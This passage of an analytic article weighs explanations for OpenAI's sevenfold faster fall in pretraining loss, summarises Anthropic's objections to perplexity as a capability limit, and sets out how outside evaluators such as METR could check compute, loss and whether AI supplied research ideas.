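| More compute | The largest training runs grew much faster than before, and the old recipe would have reached a similar loss with as much compute |
| More or better data | The old recipe does much better on the new data |
| Ideas from people | People proposed the recipe changes that lowered the loss most |
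| People's ideas, tested faster by agents | People proposed those changes, but far more of them reached a test each month |
| Ideas from AI | Agents proposed those changes and chose how to test them |
| A change in measurement | The acceleration disappears when old and new models predict the same fresh text |

Only the fifth explanation requires AI to have produced the insight. Under the fourth, AI would still have sped up progress, but only through execution. Several of the explanations could be true at once, and the curve does not show which ones are.

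The sevenfold figure also compares the recent pace with an unusually slow period, when OpenAI's progress came mostly from post-training and reasoning models. If the company later put more people and chips into pretraining, the loss would have fallen faster even if its researchers were no better than before. If the loss had fallen by 0.05 a year in the earlier period instead of 0.022, the recent rate of 0.156 would be about three times the earlier one.

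The recent period is also only eight months long, so a rate of 0.156 a year amounts to a fall of about 0.10, which one unusually large model might produce. If AI wrote some of the code in the test, newer models might predict it better partly because they write code in a similar way.

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and Pachocki suggested measuring this by perplexity. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

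OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Its models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their loss hardly changed. Loss falling seven times faster therefore does not mean that AI is improving seven times faster.

The other two objections apply mostly to using loss as a limit. A company that had to keep its base model's loss above some level could still make the finished model more capable through reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. It could also make its loss look worse than it is. But gaming can affect a historical record too, because training on code very similar to the test would lower a model's loss without making the model better in general.

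### What outside evaluators could check

Some outsiders have already seen far more of an AI company's internal information than the public has. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and examined data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

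Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators could start by having experienced researchers grade a random sample of 300 of the automation index's 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's grades. With that sample, the evaluators could estimate the share of tasks at AL4 to within about five percentage points. They could also interview the people who did the work to find out who chose each experiment, which a message log may not show.

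Compute is easier to check, and checking it would help test the first explanation for the falling loss. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as saying that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But during METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

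To compare pretraining loss, evaluators could write new text, keep it private and have every model in the record predict it. They should divide each model's total loss by the number of characters, because the average loss per token depends on how the model splits the text. For example, if two models each have a total loss of 3.6 on a 12-character line, they predicted it equally well, and both have a loss of 0.3 per character. But if one model splits the line into four tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.2.

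To find out whether AI supplied the insight, evaluators would have to trace individual changes to the training recipe. They could list the changes that went into a company's latest large model, remove each one in a smaller run to measure its contribution, and search the logs for who proposed it, designed the test and interpreted the result. If agents proposed 12 of 20 changes but those 12 produced only a tenth of the improvement, counting proposals would overstate AI's contribution, because people would have proposed the changes behind the other nine-tenths. The smaller runs might misjudge changes that help only at full scale, so evaluators would also need the results of any large-scale tests the company ran before adopting the changes.
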